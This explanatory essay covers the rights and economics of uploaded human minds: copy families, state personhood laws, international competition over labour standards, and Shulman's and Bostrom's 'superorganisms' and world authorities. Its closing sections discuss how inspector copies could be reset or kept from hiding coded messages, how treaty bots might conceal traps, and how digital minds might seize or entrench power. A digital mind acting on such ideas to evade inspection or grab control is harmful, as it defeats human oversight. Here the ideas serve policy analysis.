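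A defender of the scheme argued that copies who end up as slaves have only themselves to blame, since they must be the kind of person who would enslave a copy. This might be somewhat persuasive at first, but much less so after the copy and the original have had twenty years of different experiences. Even at first, a person's bad character is a poor reason to leave them under the control of someone with the same character.

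English common law once treated a husband and wife as one person for many purposes. In practice, the husband controlled most of his wife's property, and she ordinarily could not make contracts. Reformers gave wives rights they could use against their husbands, which didn't require giving each couple more property. Families of copies could similarly share one vote and one income while every member kept the right to refuse deletion, call for help and leave.

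A right to leave would let a family copy itself and then split to claim another vote and income. The scheme's suggested remedy is a yearly quota for departures, based on economic growth. Excess applicants could wait on pause or at very low speed, and abused copies could move to a foster family. The foster option seems essential, since an abused copy should not have to choose between staying with its abuser and a long wait on pause. The copy could leave at once if the foster family received no extra vote or income until a place opened in the quota.

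Individual uploads could still have unequal lives if every family received the same income. Suppose 99 families have ten members each and one has 100,000. The largest family would contain about 99 percent of all uploads but receive only 1 percent of the income. The policy would protect small families from the choices of large ones, but most uploads could still be desperately poor.

### Uploads under present law

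Before Ana's upload could claim any of these rights in its own name, a court would have to recognise it as a person. Some US legislators have tried to stop courts from recognising AI systems as persons, and their wording could affect uploads.

| State | Where the measure stands | Would its wording cover an upload? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law in force since July 2022 | Probably, though "artificial intelligence" has no definition in the statute |
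| Utah | Law in force since May 2024 | Probably, for the same broad reason as in Idaho |
| Ohio | House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025 and sent to a House committee | Almost certainly |

Idaho's statute denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Ana's lawyer could argue that her upload is a human mind in a new medium, not an artificial intelligence, because nobody designed how it thinks. The other side could reply that the upload's intelligence runs on a machine, which is an inanimate object. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise the personhood of AI and things such as plants and bodies of water, so the argument there would be similar. No court has decided a case like this.

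Ohio's bill defines AI to include any software that simulates humanlike cognitive functions such as learning, so an emulation with those functions would be hard to exclude. The bill would treat all such systems as nonsentient and bar them from owning property, marrying or running a company. It will lapse unless the legislature passes it by the end of 2026, when the session ends.

The law could protect uploads even if it denied them personhood. Idaho punishes cruelty to animals although animals are not legal persons, and people throughout the United States can leave money in trust for a pet. A legislature could use similar laws to forbid torturing an upload or to fund its retirement. Ohio's proposal would make this harder because it would declare by statute that uploads feel nothing.

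Ana's upload might also wake up with no money. If the scan destroyed Ana's brain, the usual legal tests would count her as dead, and her property would go to her heirs. The upload could remember saving for a house and watch Ana's daughter inherit it. A trust set up before the scan might help, but a human trustee would have to enforce it.

### The country next door

Suppose one country requires an endowment for every copy, and uploads there earn $20 an hour. Its neighbour allows unrestricted copying, which pushes wages down to $10. A company that needs invoices checked can send them abroad and receive the results in seconds, so the first country's uploads will lose their jobs unless it also controls what its companies buy from abroad.

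Shulman thinks that an upload economy might double every few weeks, so such differences could quickly affect military power as well. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. If the permissive country's economy doubles every four weeks and the protective country's every five, the permissive country's will be about six times as large after a year. Other countries might abandon their own protections to keep up, or the richer country might disarm them. But if a protection slowed growth by 0.1 percent, the difference after a year would be less than 1 percent. Storage and cheap retirement for long-lived workers might therefore survive competition much more easily than a doubled wage or a ban on spurs.

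Human labour standards have faced the same pressure at a slower pace. American states that restricted child labour worried about competition from states whose mills employed children. In 1916 Congress banned interstate shipments from factories that used workers under 14. Roland Dagenhart, whose two sons worked in a North Carolina cotton mill, challenged the law, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1918. Congress passed a lasting national law in 1938, and the Court upheld it in 1941. The states needed a common authority to protect children from this competition, but a national one was enough.

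No such authority exists between countries. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, cannot force a government to obey its treaties. Every member has ratified its treaty against the worst forms of child labour, yet the agency and UNICEF estimated that 138 million children were still in child labour in 2024, down from about 246 million in 2000. Standards have therefore spread without a world government, helped by schooling and rising incomes, but slowly and incompletely.

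Uploads would have less time, because an employer could send a million workers abroad over a network, while moving a cotton mill takes months. Customs officers can turn away a shirt made by children, but they can't tell from an invoice who checked it. However, a million uploads would need large data centres, which are easier to find than workshops. Chomanski suggests that investigators might look for unusual electricity use. Countries that controlled the supply of advanced chips could also refuse to sell them to places that allowed slavery.

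In *AI regulation*, Lancieri studies how countries and companies already behave strategically in the international competition over AI rules. Chomanski hopes that competition between governments could help uploads, because if uploads could choose their citizenship, countries would offer them better protection to attract their taxes. That would work for an upload with savings and control over its own file. But under free copying, employers usually decide where a new upload starts, so governments would compete to please employers. An upload started in a country that forbids it to leave could not move to a better one.

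Bostrom and Shulman warned the most ethical countries and companies not to adopt rules so burdensome that they fall behind, and preferred rules that many countries adopt together. They also thought calls for government regulation were premature because so little was known. This is sensible advice about expensive rules, but it doesn't justify deleting uploaded workers when storing them would cost a cent an hour.

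### Workers who would waive every right

In his 2010 paper, Shulman argues that competition could favour uploads who do not want to be protected. They could form what he calls a superorganism, a group of related uploads who are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims and would accept deletion after every short task. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best results and delete the rest. Copies from one well-tested file would start with the same loyalties, and if each ran only briefly, their values would have little time to diverge.

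At subsistence wages, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid uploads who cared about their own survival. A right to refuse deletion would not slow the superorganism down, because its members would never refuse. A ban on deletion would, but a country that imposed one would grow more slowly than a country that didn't.

Superorganisms might also be dangerous to others. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90 percent of the attackers. Self-interested uploads would be horrified, but a superorganism might see no great loss, since it could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and run replacements for its dead. Bostrom and Shulman add that threats of individual punishment would not deter such minds, so laws might have to target the superorganism's goals or whoever created it.

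In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson saw the paper as another argument for an idea he had debated with Yudkowsky, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. One reason for doubt is that identical minds have the same weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker with one copy could experiment until he found a way to manipulate it, then use the same method on the whole group. A superorganism that could win a price war might therefore still be easy to subvert.

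### Could only a world authority hold the line?

Shulman concludes that superorganisms would come to predominate unless global governance could control the competition. Bostrom had argued in 2004 that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could stop evolution from eliminating what we value. He calls a single authority at the highest level a "singleton". It could be a world government or an alliance that settles only a few essential questions.

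Superorganisms might themselves make such an authority possible. Shulman describes inspection teams of copied uploads from every member country. The inspectors would work inside a program whose code everyone could read, and each could warn the world if another broke the rules. Their messages would be short and public, which would make it hard to hide coded information in them. The members could regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier state to stop them from taking military secrets home. The teams could look for hidden copies and illegal experiments as well as weapons.

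Bostrom and Shulman propose a similar use for "treaty bots", digital minds built to enforce an agreement. If two countries distrust each other, the less technologically sophisticated one could design the bot and the other could inspect it. This would make it harder to hide a trap, but it would fail if the less sophisticated country could not build a capable bot. They think humans would need unusually stable institutions in any case. If a society ran at a thousand times human speed and had a revolution every hundred subjective years, there would be one about every five weeks of calendar time.

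The same stability could preserve a tyranny. Shulman notes that a government might have one police officer for each of its other residents, all identical and loyal, and could reset each officer to a saved copy before it developed doubts. It could use this force to defend a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state. Human tyrants grow old and their guards sometimes change sides, but an uploaded tyrant with guards restored from saved copies would have neither problem. If the government ruled the whole world, its victims would have no foreign country to help them or take them in.

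A world authority could also be badly wrong without being cruel. If its founders believed integrated information theory, they might conclude that uploads on ordinary computers felt almost nothing and needed no protection. If there were several independent countries instead, at least some would probably disagree. Bostrom and Shulman recommend against making too many permanent decisions early, especially ones that could remove people's desire to reverse them.

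The claim that only a single authority could protect uploads is most convincing for expensive measures, such as a ban on spurs. Spurs could be so productive that any country allowing them would have a very large advantage. The claim is less convincing for storage, cheap retirement and a ban on torture that adds nothing to output. A group of countries with most of the world's chips might enforce those protections by inspecting large data centres and cutting off hardware to places that refused. They would miss some abuse on small private machines, but a world government might miss it too.
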